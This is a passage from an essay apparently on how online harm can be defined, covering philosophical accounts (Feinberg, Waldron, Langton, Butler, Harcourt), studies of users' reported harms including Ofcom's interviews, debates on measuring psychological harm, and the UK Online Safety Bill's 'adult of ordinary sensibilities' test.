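A great deal depends on what counts as "wrongful". Philosophical Disquisitions (2023), a blog, sets out an argument by the philosopher Melina Constantine Bell, who adopts Feinberg's idea of a setback to interests and concludes that bigoted insults, including many racist and sexist jokes, harm people and that the state may restrict them. Bell and Cohen could both be right, since a slur differs from a seminar discussion. Much of what people write in comment threads falls somewhere between the two, though, and the definition of harm can't be used to classify it until someone has decided which ways of speaking wrong the listener.

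Cohen's view lets platforms restrict more speech than governments may. He argues that owners may refuse speech on their own property even if it would harm nobody elsewhere, though he thinks a private college would be very unwise to do so. By the same reasoning, a company could remove insults that the state should allow.

### Equal standing as an interest

Reputation is a familiar interest, and several philosophers have argued that a person's standing as an equal is one too. Collis Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes Joseph Raz, who held that denying people what is due to them is a way of harming them. If equal respect is due to everyone, then publicly denying it to someone could harm them before anybody acts on the denial.

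Jeremy Waldron applied this idea to hate speech in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He imagines a Muslim father in New Jersey, out walking with his two children, who sees a sign telling people not to serve Muslims, speak to them or let them in. Waldron argues that in a decent society, people can go about their business confident that strangers will treat them as members of it. He calls this confidence "assurance" and sees it as a public good to which everyone contributes a little. The sign warns the father not to count on being welcome, and it tells people who agree with it that others share their view.

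Waldron says he does not want to protect anyone from offence. The father may feel hurt, but in Waldron's view the law should protect his standing. Someone who ridicules the teachings of Islam may offend him deeply without damaging that standing. Waldron worries most about things that stay in view, such as posters and printed pages, and posts can stay up for years. But everybody who turns the corner sees the sign, whereas a platform may recommend a hateful post mainly to people likely to enjoy it. Such a post encourages people who already agree with it, and its targets may never know it exists.

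In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) do not count disrespect as harm. They define harm through needs instead of interests. One person harms another by damaging the capacities the other uses to meet his needs, or by creating conditions that interfere with using them. For human beings these include the capacity to judge what is just and to form a view of how to live. Harm must therefore be a causal effect, and disrespect need not have any effect on the person disrespected. Laws that forbid an ethnic minority to move around a country disrespect even those villagers in the minority who would never have left home and whose lives are unchanged. They argue that if the state should act against disrespect, it should admit that it has reasons for coercion other than harm.

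They don't quite keep to this. In a note they count sexual assault as a harm because it may damage the victim's capacities or affront her status as a person. If an affront to status is enough there, they need to explain why the sign in New Jersey is different. The difference may be that an assault is also an act on someone's body. Waldron could meet their causal test in many cases, because a father who stops taking his children to the shops has lost some of his freedom to live as he chooses.

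### Words that subordinate

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon had already made a stronger claim in the 1980s. She and the writer Andrea Dworkin argued that pornography is a form of sex discrimination, and she helped to draft an ordinance based on that view, which Indianapolis passed in 1984. It defined pornography as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women" in pictures or words, if the material also presented women in one of six listed ways, such as enjoying pain or rape. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts"* stresses that on this definition pornography is itself an act of subordination and doesn't merely cause it. MacKinnon was claiming constitutive harm, which consists in the act of speaking rather than in what the speech later causes.

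In *Speech acts and unspeakable acts* (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton used the work of J. L. Austin to try to show how a picture could be an act of this kind. Austin had pointed out that people do things with words. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. He separated what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or ordering, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as frightening the listener.

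Langton's example is "Whites only", said by someone deciding who may vote. According to an essay in *Populo Volume 2 Issue 1*, she looks for three marks of speech that subordinates. The words rank black people as inferior, make it legitimate to discriminate against them, and take away a power, in this case the vote. Saying the words does all of this, regardless of what listeners go on to think or do.

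Langton argues that pornography can likewise rank women and legitimate violence against them. According to *Langton*, an MIT lecture handout, the crucial issue is what authority pornography has. An election official has the authority to say who votes, but nobody appointed pornographers to say how men may treat women. In *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, Langton (2015) takes a broad view of authority, and her examples include a slave master, a father, a doctor and a quack doctor. The quack is the most useful example for social media, because he has authority only while patients take him for a doctor. A dieting influencer could have that sort of authority over a girl who asks nobody else about food.

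In a school group chat, a pupil's power to exclude a classmate depends on authority. The pupil who runs the chat can exclude her by removing her and writing that she is out. If another pupil writes that nobody likes her, whether that excludes her depends on how far the others let that pupil decide who belongs.

Langton's *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (2026), a draft for a New York colloquium, uses the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain silencing. Some rules impose duties, such as the rule against theft. Others give people powers, such as the power to marry or make a will. Breaking a rule against theft is an offence, while leaving a necessary signature off a will only makes it void. Until the law changed in 2013 and 2014, two men in Britain could have spoken the words of a marriage ceremony and still not been married. Langton thinks social rules also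 give and withhold powers, and that people can be silenced by lacking one. In an example from her 1993 paper, a woman says no, but the man doesn't recognise it as a refusal because of what he has learned to expect. Langton admits that she still lacks a key piece, an account of the social rules that give people the power to do ordinary things with words.

### The court that granted the harm

Booksellers, publishers and readers challenged the Indianapolis ordinance, and a federal appeals court struck it down in *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut*. Judge Frank Easterbrook (1985), writing for the court, accepted the city's premises that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, and that women's subordinate status leads to lower pay, injury at home and rape on the streets. But he thought this "simply demonstrates the power of pornography as speech", because the effects depend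 on "mental intermediation", or what viewers think. He noted that Hitler's speeches affected how some Germans saw Jews, and that religion and television shape people too. Allowing regulation whenever speech conditions people, he wrote, "would be the end of freedom of speech".

He also objected that the ordinance favoured one view of women. It permitted sexually explicit material that showed women as equals and forbade material that showed them as submissive, however great its literary or political value. He questioned how the city would treat *Ulysses* and the *Iliad*. Media Coalition records that the U.S. Supreme Court summarily affirmed the decision in 1986.

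*Hudnut* is a clear example of protecting speech despite its harm, as Schauer recommends, but Easterbrook conceded less than he seems to. In a footnote he said that the studies conflict and are very difficult to interpret. He accepted the city's finding only in the sense that some evidence supported it and judges must leave such disputed questions of fact to legislators. Judge Luther Swygert agreed that the ordinance was unconstitutional but thought Easterbrook's broad remarks about conditioning unnecessary. Stronger studies would not have changed the result in *Hudnut*, but weak studies helped to defeat California's law on video games in *Brown*, where the Supreme Court was much less deferential.

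Easterbrook accepted some liability for words. Libel law compensates people for damage to their reputations, and a state may punish those who force performers to appear in films. If a mob had burned down a black family's house straight after a Ku Klux Klan rally, he thought the victims could have recovered damages from the speaker. But the harm would have to flow directly from the speech, and the speaker would need some element of intent. A platform that recommended a violent video to a boy who later hit somebody would rarely meet either condition.

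A defender of Langton can reply that Easterbrook looked mainly at what pornography leads men to think and do. He did consider the idea that pornography is itself the injury, and rightly answered that a book about slavery is not itself slavery. But "Whites only" at a polling station is an order that segregates, and American courts don't protect it just because it consists of words. Whether a film is more like the book or the order depends on the speaker's authority. Easterbrook's argument is therefore stronger for most of what appears online, since few people who post have the authority to give orders. Even if a speaker did, Easterbrook could still object to a law that forbids only one view of women.

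### The gap between words and injury

Judith Butler, a feminist philosopher, criticised MacKinnon on different grounds in *Excitable Speech* (1997). As Harcourt summarises the argument, Butler denies that pornography's harm to women is constitutive, because the injury is separated from the words or pictures in space and time, and people can use that gap to resist. The word "queer" was an insult until the people it was aimed at began to use it with pride, which they could not have done if the word injured people merely by being spoken.

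Butler also distrusts the remedy, because if some words are acts of violence, judges and officials decide which ones, and they may not side with the people MacKinnon wants to protect. In the 1990s the U.S. military treated a soldier's statement that he was gay as if it were homosexual conduct, which Butler took as a warning of what happens when authorities blur speech and action.

The change in the meaning of "queer" took many years, so it does little to help a boy whose classmates are using a slur against him now. The gap between speech and its effect also varies with the speaker. If an official turns a voter away, the voter cannot reinterpret the refusal and vote anyway. Langton can accept that attempts to subordinate people sometimes fail, because Austin's theory already allows for speech acts that misfire. She also suggests answering harmful speech by undermining the power that makes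 it harmful instead of contradicting it, which is close to what Butler recommends. They differ in how far they would trust the law. A ban is less necessary if listeners can take away a speaker's authority themselves, and Butler is more confident that they can.

### Could anyone test a claim of constitutive harm?

If dieting videos cause eating disorders, girls who watch them should develop more disorders than they would have without the videos, and a good enough experiment could refute that causal claim. No such experiment could refute the claim that a "Whites only" order subordinates black voters, because the order would take away their right to vote even if every black resident of a town had planned to stay at home on election day.

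Evidence can still bear on parts of the claim. Authority is a social fact, so researchers can ask teenagers whom they believe about food or sex, and check whether they change their behaviour when a particular influencer changes her advice. Langton's point about refusal could also be studied by experiment. Some men would watch the material and others would not, then all of them would watch recorded conversations and say whether the woman had refused. If both groups recognised refusals equally well, that would count against the idea that the material takes away a woman's power to refuse. The result would not be decisive, since a single viewing is a poor substitute for years of viewing. Easterbrook made a similar point in his footnote, where he said that it is difficult to measure what any particular speech adds because speech works largely through socialisation.

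This experiment tests a claim about what causes men to misunderstand women. Langton's theory depends on causal claims like this wherever a speaker's power has no official source. An election official's authority comes from a statute that anyone can read, but a pornographer's authority, if he has any, comes from what his audience has learned, and somebody has to show that they learned it from him.

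Researchers could test part of Waldron's argument by surveying members of a minority on whether they expect fair treatment from strangers, and comparing towns where hostile signs have gone up with similar towns where they haven't. If the answers were the same, Waldron could still say that the signs attacked people's standing without reducing their confidence. No survey could count against that claim, which is a moral judgement about what people owe each other. The judgement may be sound, since most of us would say that a newspaper wrongs a man by falsely calling him a thief, even if no reader believes it. But a legislator who relies on it should argue for it as a moral judgement rather than present it as a research finding.

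Waldron and McLeod could agree that the sign went up, that the father read it, and that he kept shopping where he always had, but they would still disagree about whether the sign had harmed him.

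## The view that harm is what users experience and report

On this view, the people who experience something online are best placed to say whether it harmed them, and researchers should build their account of harm from what they report. Waldron and McLeod can argue about the father in New Jersey without consulting him, whereas this simpler approach would start with his own account. It suits regulators, who need to know what users go through before they can write rules about it.

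### Ordinary posts that hurt a few people

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed twelve people about everyday posts that distress them for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* One participant, given the pseudonym Aisha, had recently had a miscarriage when a friend's pregnancy announcement appeared in her feed. She did not blame her friend, but the post devastated her, and she could only unfollow the friend or keep seeing the updates. Another, called Rex, was recovering from binge-eating disorder. Pictures of food set off his cravings, and his friends constantly photographed their dinners. A third participant was so afraid of centipedes that they threw their phone when they saw a picture of one, and the phone broke.

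No sensible platform would ban these posts, and the stricter definitions of harm exclude them. Grief is a normal emotion, so English law would not compensate Aisha for it. Her friend wronged nobody, so under Feinberg's definition the post hurt Aisha but did not harm her. People who define harm by what users experience think both definitions miss something important. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh put pregnancy loss at 10% to 20% of known pregnancies, so many people are in Aisha's position, and a company will not know who they are unless they tell it.

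Accepting Aisha's account of harm doesn't require anyone to remove the announcement. The two researchers built a browser extension in which a user describes in ordinary language what she wants to avoid. AI models then blur, redraw or rewrite that part of a post on her screen alone, so Rex can see who came to dinner without seeing the food. This addresses one worry about counting distress as harm, that a majority could use its distress to silence people it dislikes, because one user's filter doesn't change what anyone else sees. For the same reason, the tool can't help someone whose classmates are reading a rumour about her.

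Users also report harms that a moderator searching for insults would miss. In *Losing One's Story*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 25 Reddit users in 2023 who had gone to the site for support and who were poor, unemployed, less educated or from a racial or ethnic minority. Strangers had questioned, reinterpreted or talked over their accounts of their own lives, often without being abusive. The researchers call this "narrative harm", and some participants responded by saying less about themselves. *Beyond Harassment* (2026), a study of disabled people in social virtual reality, found broad labels such as "psychological harm" too coarse to show how a harm connects to a person's disability.

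### Four kinds of harm

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, tried to turn people's judgements into a general scheme. Over ten months they interviewed 52 people by video call and asked each to sort 20 cards from most to least severe while thinking aloud. Each card named a type of content, such as hate speech or animal abuse, and described a few examples in writing, because the researchers thought it unethical to show real ones. They then looked for recurring reasons in the transcripts, checked those reasons with later participants, and identified four kinds of harm.

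| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily injury, including self-injury, sexual abuse and death | Murder |
| Emotional | Anything from annoyance to trauma, brief or lasting | Spam at the mild end, live video of abuse at the severe end |
| Relational | Damage to reputation or to personal, professional or community ties | Colleagues shun someone after intimate pictures of her spread |
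| Financial | Loss of money or property, including online accounts | Phishing, blackmail |

These kinds of harm often occur together. Participants thought sextortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate material, could involve all four. They judged how bad a harm was by its kind and also by factors such as the number of people affected, how vulnerable they were and whether they had any choice. One expert ranked physical harm above emotional harm because it is "most measurable and proximate", a reason that is partly about evidence rather than severity. Another expert thought people underrate emotional harm.

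The mildest emotional harm in this scheme is annoyance, which Feinberg would call offence rather than harm. The researchers describe what makes a harm more or less severe but leave others to set the harm threshold. If a regulator adopted their four kinds of harm without a threshold, its authority would extend to spam.

It is also doubtful how far this represents users' views. Of the 52 participants, 40 were experts, 31 of them from two companies involved in content moderation, and the 12 ordinary users all lived in North America. The cards came from the written rules of 11 platforms, so participants could not rank content outside those rules, such as a friend's pregnancy announcement. Some of the same researchers later put the question to 1,696 ordinary internet users in eight countries (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful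 content online*).

Other researchers have applied the four kinds to users' own words. In *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of posts about financial scams, coders recorded the financial, emotional, relational or legal harm that each poster reported. They were told not to count time lost to a scam unless the poster described it as a hardship, a strict application of the view that harm is what users report.

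*Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) makes the opposite complaint, that the four kinds of harm are hard to measure because they rest on what users perceive and not on observable features of the content. Its own definition covers content "expected to cause offence or harm". That is more useful to a moderator, who sees the video and not the viewer. But someone has to predict the effect, and most people would expect a pregnancy announcement to please viewers, so the definition could miss any distress it causes.

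### Ofcom interviews people who say they were harmed

In 2022, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested a model of how harm arises. Parliament was then considering the Online Safety Bill, which would make Ofcom the regulator of online platforms. Ofcom's *How people are harmed online* separates hazards, risk factors and harm. Simon, an interviewee, clicked on what he took to be a post about *Game of Thrones* and saw a picture of dismembered bodies. The picture was the hazard, his not expecting it was a risk factor (something that makes harm more likely), and the harm was his revulsion, anxiety and guilt, which soon began to fade.

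The research agency Revealing Reality interviewed 55 adults for Ofcom in sessions of one to two and a half hours. Forty-six said they had suffered significant harm from something online, 36 from legal material and 10 from material the researchers thought was illegal. The other nine had come across similar material and said it had not harmed them.

People were harmed in three ways. Some, like Simon, were harmed by a single post or message, and some by seeing similar content repeatedly. Others were harmed by messages they never saw. Somebody used a fake profile to spread rumours about Connie, an aspiring musician, to her friends and acquaintances, and she became afraid to go out in her own area.

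The most severe cases came from repeated exposure, often to material that looked harmless or even welcome at first. Aria, a student, set up an anonymous account to find people who were as unhappy as she was, and someone added her to a chat group that claimed to support girls with eating disorders but whose leaders coached them in the disorders. She stayed for a year and a half, became very thin, took an overdose and spent about a year in psychiatric care. Interviewees found it easier to recognise harm from a single shock, so Ofcom warned that single posts may get too much attention. The finding about repetition is the study's most useful one for the case of the girl with the dieting videos, because no single video would look like a cause of harm.

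Ofcom concluded that the research had confirmed the model, since every risk factor that came up fitted one of its eight groups. This was a weak test, because the groups cover the content, the person who sent it, the user's fixed traits, the user's circumstances, what else the user sees and does, the platform, other users and society at large, and it is difficult to think of a factor that would fit none of them. The nine unharmed people are more informative, because most of the risk factors were present among them too. Some had been protected by supportive people around them or by not feeling that the material was aimed at them, but nine people are too few to show which of these mattered. The study also cannot show how common any kind of harm is, because Ofcom sought out people with bad experiences.

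### Surveys that ask about particular experiences

Surveys can reach more people if the questions are specific enough. Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu (2023), in *Online Harassment*, asked American adults how much physical, sexual and psychological harm they associated with 11 kinds of harassment, described in plain terms such as "Shared sexually explicit photos of you on social media". Respondents rated the sharing of such photos, doxxing and damage to reputation as the most harmful. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, but the survey's description also included a threat of physical harm, which may explain part of its high rating. In a second survey, people rated repeated harassment as worse than a single incident. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not rate harassment by a group as worse than harassment by one person.

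These are ratings of perceived harm, and people who have had the experience may judge it differently. In other surveys, researchers ask respondents whether something has happened to them. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) lists such questions beside the figures that companies collect. For misuse of a person's image, survey researchers have asked people whether someone used their photos "in an inappropriate way", but the entry for industry metrics is "None". The obvious reason is that the same beach photo may be fine on a friend's page and humiliating on a stranger's, and often only the person in it can tell the difference.

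### Osman's seventeen tools

The psychologist Magda Osman thinks lawmakers have moved ahead of the science. Osman (2025), in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce ‘psychological harm’ online*, points out that laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act refer to psychological harm or mental distress, typically without a detailed definition. Psychologists can't simply supply one, because they disagree about where psychological harm ends and mental disorder begins, and they have no standard measure of it. Jenkins and Ayton (2025), in *Risk and the regulatory challenges of smart consumer products*, suspect that psychological harm is a common-sense idea rather than a specific phenomenon that scientists have identified.

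Osman's main example is cyberbullying, for which there are 17 measurement tools that are inconsistent with one another. Osman says some miss cases severe enough to need psychiatric treatment, while others fail to exclude people who are faking. The number comes from *Cyberbullying definitions and measurements in children and adolescents* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 25 studies. Its descriptions show that Osman is slightly wrong about the tools, because most record what bullies did, to whom and how often, but not how much the victim suffered. An early one covered seven behaviours, including name-calling, threats and spreading rumours.

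Harm is hard to measure from victimisation scores because a tough child and a fragile one could have the same score. The scores are not comparable across studies either, because one tool covers the past seven days, another covers the past year, and some studies give children no definition of cyberbullying. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of how many children had been victims ran from 14% to 57.5%. Part of that range must reflect real differences between places and years, but nobody can say how much. The scores do carry some information about harm. In one study, children with higher victimisation scores also tended to report more anxiety, depression and loneliness.

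As a remedy, Osman recommends a definition by the psychologist Amanda Heath, "a sustained drop in stable functioning, negatively impacting wellbeing". It requires a baseline of functioning, as a claim for physical injury does, so that an assessor can see what changed. The time a person takes to recover indicates how severe the harm was. Simon would probably not qualify, because his disgust soon faded. Aria plainly would. The girl with the dieting videos is harder to judge, because what happened to her isn't obviously a drop in functioning, and few fifteen-year-olds function stably enough to give a good baseline.

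Comparing people with their own past can also miss a harm. Suppose a boy is recovering from depression, and his score on a depression questionnaire falls from 15 to 12 over a summer in which he watches bleak videos every night. Without the videos, it might have fallen to 6. His functioning has not dropped, but the videos have left him worse off than he would have been. Heath's definition on its own would miss this harm, while Osman's proposed test of cause would catch it because it compares him with how he would have been without the content.

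Heath is less hopeful than Osman about using the definition. In the abstract of *Commentary on ‘psychological harm’* (2025), Heath concludes that susceptibility to psychological harm is measurable, but that a metric of the harm itself "is fraught with problems and may not be worthwhile". Osman's article does not mention this.

### Concept creep

In 2016 Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, published "Concept Creep: Psychology's Expanding Concepts of Harm and Pathology". He did not expect it to draw him into politics, according to McBain (2022) in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*. Haslam argued that psychologists had stretched words such as abuse, bullying and trauma to cover new kinds of event and also milder ones. If he is right, users may now report as harm experiences that their parents would have considered merely unpleasant, and the number of users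 counted as harmed could rise even if life online stayed the same.

Researchers often define cyberbullying loosely. The psychologist Dan Olweus defined bullying by intention to harm, repetition and an imbalance of power. Zhang and colleagues found seven different definitions of cyberbullying that researchers had given to young people. All seven included intention, four included repetition and only two included an imbalance of power, so a single post meant to hurt an equal would count as cyberbullying under some of them.

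In 2019, Ekaterina Vylomova, Sean Murphy and Haslam used software to track harm-related words through the abstracts of psychology articles published since 1980. "Addiction" had spread from drugs to gaming and the internet, and "harassment" and "trauma" had shifted towards psychological meanings. This is good evidence of how psychologists write, but weaker evidence of how teenagers answer surveys. A word can also come to cover new kinds of event without covering milder ones.

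The definition of trauma has also narrowed in some respects. *Defining the concept of psychological trauma*, by Engelhard, Krypotos and colleagues, describes a debate over what counts as trauma that began after psychiatrists recognised post-traumatic stress disorder more than 40 years ago. In 2013 the American diagnostic manual ruled out exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures as a cause of the disorder, unless it was part of a person's work. Under that rule a paid moderator who watches videos of killings may qualify for the diagnosis, while a child who finds the same videos in a feed may not.

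People who rely on users' reports can answer that a broader definition is sometimes a better one. When England made controlling or coercive behaviour in a relationship a crime in 2015, the law deliberately covered conduct that an older idea of domestic violence had left out. Whether a particular broadening corrects a definition or inflates it is a value judgement that can't be made by counting words.

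Researchers can also avoid the disputed words. If a survey asks whether someone sent the respondent a sexual picture in the past month, her answer does not depend on what she thinks harassment means. However, it does not show whether the picture harmed her. The survey could ask whether the picture upset her, but people may now call themselves upset more readily than they used to.

### Reports that nobody can check

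Zeelenberg and Kogler (2025), in *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument*, accept that psychological harm is real and can be severe. They doubt that a policy of preventing it is workable, because such harm is hard to assess objectively, which invites fraud, and because nobody can reliably predict what will harm someone else.

The risk of fraud depends on what a person gains by reporting harm. Someone who sues for damages has a reason to exaggerate that someone filling in an anonymous survey does not, and Osman would ask in such lawsuits for independent corroboration, including physical or behavioural effects. Many reports can also be checked against records. A man in Ofcom's study lost £3,000 to a woman who courted him online and may not have existed, and his bank would have a record of the payments. A diagnosis is also less independent of judgement than it looks. Cooper (2021),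 in *On Harm*, discusses the philosopher Jerome Wakefield's account of mental disorder as harmful dysfunction, in which "harmful" is itself a value term.

A company does not have to predict which posts will hurt Aisha if she can tell it. This works for people who already know what kinds of post hurt them, but it does not prevent the first shock, which Ofcom's interviewees often described as bad because it was unexpected.

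An honest and accurate report of harm does not settle whether the speakers did something wrong. Mahalah, who is Jewish and was born in Israel, told Ofcom's researchers that she felt increasingly alienated over several months as brands and other users took pro-Palestinian positions online. She became worried about telling colleagues at a new job that she was Israeli. There is no reason to doubt her, but much of what she saw was political opinion, and people on the other side of the conflict could describe their own months online in similar terms. If a regulator treated every such report as a reason to restrict the posts, it would have to restrict both sides. Reports of this kind are better evidence that people need help than that speakers have done something wrong.

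### Users who don't notice, or don't mind

Some people suffer effects that they never report. Ofcom recruited people who knew that something had harmed them, so it could not include people misled by false information. A man who has come to believe from posts that vaccines contain microchips would say that the posts had informed him. Users' answers also differ between two of Osman's fields of interest, smart household products and social media. Jenkins and Ayton report that when a survey team asked people to name the biggest risk of devices such as smart door locks and pet feeders, only 0.49% of the answers mentioned anything psychological. The devices may cause no psychological harm, or people may not think of stress as a risk, and the answers alone can't show which is true.

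In its research with children, Ofcom quotes Lucy, a sixteen-year-old who was thirteen when a schoolmate sent her unsolicited nude pictures. At the time, she said, such things "feel like validation". Three years later she thought it had been bad, and she had come to post less to avoid unwanted attention. Researchers who had asked her at thirteen would have recorded no harm. One reply is to ask people again later and trust that answer, which is usually better informed. But in the meantime Lucy had also learned from other people how a girl ought to regard such pictures, and a defender of Haslam could say that she had learned to use the word harm more widely.

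Another reply, close to Mill's view of voluntary choice, is to accept what adults say about themselves even when others think they are wrong. This reply is much weaker for the fifteen-year-old, who says she likes the dieting videos. If her mother says the videos are harming her, and the girl agrees with her mother at twenty, the reports conflict, and someone other than the girl has to decide which to act on.

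## The view that lawmakers and the public must decide what counts as harm

If a girl says that dieting videos did her no harm and her mother says they did, a regulator needs a rule for choosing between them. Doctors, philosophers and users each offer one. Some people think that none of these groups has the authority to impose its rule on everybody else, and that in a democracy elected lawmakers should decide. They think lawmakers should openly choose which effects the law will treat as harm, within the limits set by basic rights, then write the decision into a statute and answer for it at the next election.

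Part of the case for this view comes from scholars who think that the idea of harm can't settle political arguments by itself.

### Everybody claims harm

In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to shut down their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Harcourt begins with this vote because the campaign's supporters, who might once have called drinking immoral, argued that it caused harm. Mayor Richard Daley talked about home values, children and old people, and denied that he was trying to impose prohibition. Harcourt found the same change in American arguments about prostitution, drugs and loitering. When New York and San Francisco moved to close gay bathhouses in the mid-1980s, the debate was about the spread of AIDS, not the morality of gay sex.

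In the 1960s the harm principle could settle an argument about whether to ban something. The English judge Patrick Devlin thought that society could enforce its moral code by law, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that it should not punish conduct merely for being immoral. Hart's answer fails once campaigners can point to a real harm from practically anything they want to ban. Drug policy is one of Harcourt's examples. Ethan Nadelmann, who wanted to reform the drug laws, called for policies that would reduce the total harm from drugs and from the effort to suppress them. Barry McCaffrey, the official in charge of federal drug policy, replied that drug use contributed to 50,000 deaths a year and that "all drug policies claim to reduce harm". Because both men appealed to harm, the harm principle could not settle their disagreement.

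Feinberg left legislators to weigh one harm against another, but he suggested comparing how vital each interest is to the person who has it, how far other interests support it, and its "inherent moral quality". Harcourt objects that nobody can work out the moral quality of an interest from the notion of harm. He thinks the harm principle only ever excluded anything because its defenders also relied on other values. These were human self-development for Mill, the prevention of suffering for Hart, and equal respect for Feinberg.

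Harcourt considers two replies. One is that the harm principle still protects some conduct that many people consider immoral, such as lying without fraud. The other is that the principle works well enough if people check claims of harm more strictly, as Harcourt had done with the theory that minor disorder leads to serious crime. He answers that most human activities involve some harm and that public disapproval creates more. If people despise a bar, for example, the houses next to it may lose value.

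Harcourt's argument is convincing where the harms on both sides are real, as they often are online. A forum where teenagers write about self-harm may teach one girl a method and persuade another to see a doctor. But checking the facts is more useful than he allows, because some claims of harm are false and a legislature doesn't have to weigh those.

Steven D. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, calls the principle "an empty vessel" into which advocates pour whatever values they already favour. He wants to retire it because it lets people present their values as claims about harm and so avoid defending them. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff gives an example in *Escaping the Cage of Secular Discourse*, a review of a later book by Smith. If frustrating people's strong preferences harms them, then a man who watches pornography at home harms neighbours who strongly want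 none to exist. Feinberg avoids this result by requiring that a harm also be a wrong, but he counts any "indefensible" invasion of another person's interest as a wrong. Wolterstorff agrees with Smith that the question then becomes which invasions are indefensible, and that the word harm no longer adds anything. In *A Response to Nicholas Wolterstorff*, Smith compares the principle to a gatekeeper, which he thinks secular writers have used to keep religious reasons out of public decisions while letting in their own.

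Anna Folland defends the harm principle in *Utilitas*, arguing that its critics wrongly assume it needs a complete and problem-free account of harm. That seems right for a broken wrist, which anyone can recognise as a harm without a theory. Her argument helps less with a rumour or a dieting video, where people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was harm. Smith's charge also goes too far. A campaigner who claims harm has to name somebody who is worse off, and opponents can check that claim. For example, they can use sales records to check whether houses near Chicago's bars sold for less, which they couldn't do with the claim that drinking is a sin.

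### Why leave it to a legislature?

Harcourt thinks the collapse of the harm principle may do some good. People who accept that there is harm on both sides have to count the harm a ban does to the person it restricts, and may come to prefer narrow remedies to broad prohibitions. They also have to argue openly about their values. A legislature is an obvious place for that argument because its debates are public. Voters can also elect a new legislature to repeal its decisions, but they have no similar control over a psychiatric manual or a company's rules.

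A vote decides which effects the law will act on, but it can't make an effect harmful, any more than it can make a bridge safe. People who hold this view can therefore still think that a legislature got the answer wrong. They claim that lawmakers and the public have the authority to choose while the disagreement continues.

Rights have to limit what lawmakers and the public can count as harm, because a majority could otherwise vote to call any unpopular opinion harmful. American courts enforce such a limit, as they did against California's law on violent games. But Tahzib reports Raz's view that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights and duties. If Raz is right, lawmakers can't define harm first and check that definition against rights afterwards, because defining harm already requires a position on rights.

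### Britain starts with a list

The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper*, which proposed an online regulator in April 2019, has a table of 23 kinds of content and activity but does not define harm. Thirteen are under the heading "Harms with a clear definition" and are mostly crimes, such as hate crime and the sale of illegal drugs. Eight, including trolling, intimidation and disinformation, have "a less clear definition". The remaining two are children's access to pornography and their access to other unsuitable material, and the second of these also covers excessive screen time.

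The ministers kept the list open, calling it "neither exhaustive nor fixed", so that the regulator could act quickly against new kinds of harm. Companies would have had to guess what might be added. Ministers also left out some effects they clearly considered harmful, such as distress from a breach of data protection law, because other laws already dealt with them. The list therefore showed which harms they wanted this regulator to handle.

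Ministers also promised action against anything that threatened "our way of life", including content that reduced trust. In the House of Lords that month, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2019), in *Online Harms*, complained that the plan covered only private harms such as cyberbullying and fraud, and ignored harms to public goods, democracy, culture and media standards. This was a little unfair, since ministers had listed disinformation and warned about hostile states, though they had also said that the regulator would not police truth. Her complaint applies much better to what came later. The culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told a parliamentary committee that the law would cover misinformation only if it caused physical or psychological harm. The Carnegie UK Trust, in *What are the exclusions?*, asked whether that would include false claims about climate change, whose effects on health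 are real but indirect.

### An adult of ordinary sensibilities

Clause 46 of the government's 2021 draft bill covered legal content if a company had reasonable grounds to believe that it carried a material risk of "significant adverse physical or psychological impact on an adult of ordinary sensibilities". The lawyer Graham Smith (2021) explains in *Online Safety Bill* that the drafters needed this imaginary adult because people react differently to the same post, and a law that relied on what each reader feels would let the most easily upset reader set the standard for everyone.

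Judges have long used imaginary people of this kind, but usually to decide what happened in a single case, after hearing evidence about known individuals. The draft bill asked a company to predict how its imaginary adult would react to posts nobody had written yet. Graham Smith quotes a judge who compared the search for an average person, without a guide, to a blind man's search for a black hat in a dark room.

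The drafters took the phrase "ordinary sensibilities" from privacy law, in particular the model Naomi Campbell's case against the publisher of the *Daily Mirror*. The courts in that case asked what a *reasonable* person of ordinary sensibilities would feel if somebody disclosed private facts about them. The draft bill omitted "reasonable". Graham Smith gives the example of a post predicting that the world will end tomorrow. An ordinary person who believed it would be terrified, but a reasonable person would not believe it. He suspects that the drafters dropped the word so that the bill would cover misinformation, which harms people only if they believe it.

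The drafters had invented an average adult so that the test would not depend on individual feelings, but further rules made it depend on them in some cases. If a post was likely to affect people with a certain characteristic in particular, the company had to imagine an adult with that characteristic. Caroline Dinenage, the minister responsible, wrote that the test would leave out content that harmed only people with an unusual sensitivity such as a phobia. But she also thought companies should consider people who had been through experiences that affected them profoundly, and on a literal reading a friend's pregnancy announcement could then count as harmful to women who had recently miscarried. If the company knew something about the person a post targeted or discussed, it had to consider that person's own characteristics. Graham Smith thought people could use this rule to veto posts about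 themselves, because a company would hesitate to deny a risk once somebody had told it that a post distressed them.

The duty was mild. The Carnegie UK Trust observed in *How is legal but harmful defined and addressed?* that a company only had to "deal with" the listed kinds of legal content in its terms of service. A company could presumably have met the duty by stating that it would leave such content up. Critics expected companies to delete the content anyway, as a precaution.

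### Ministers drop the duty for adults

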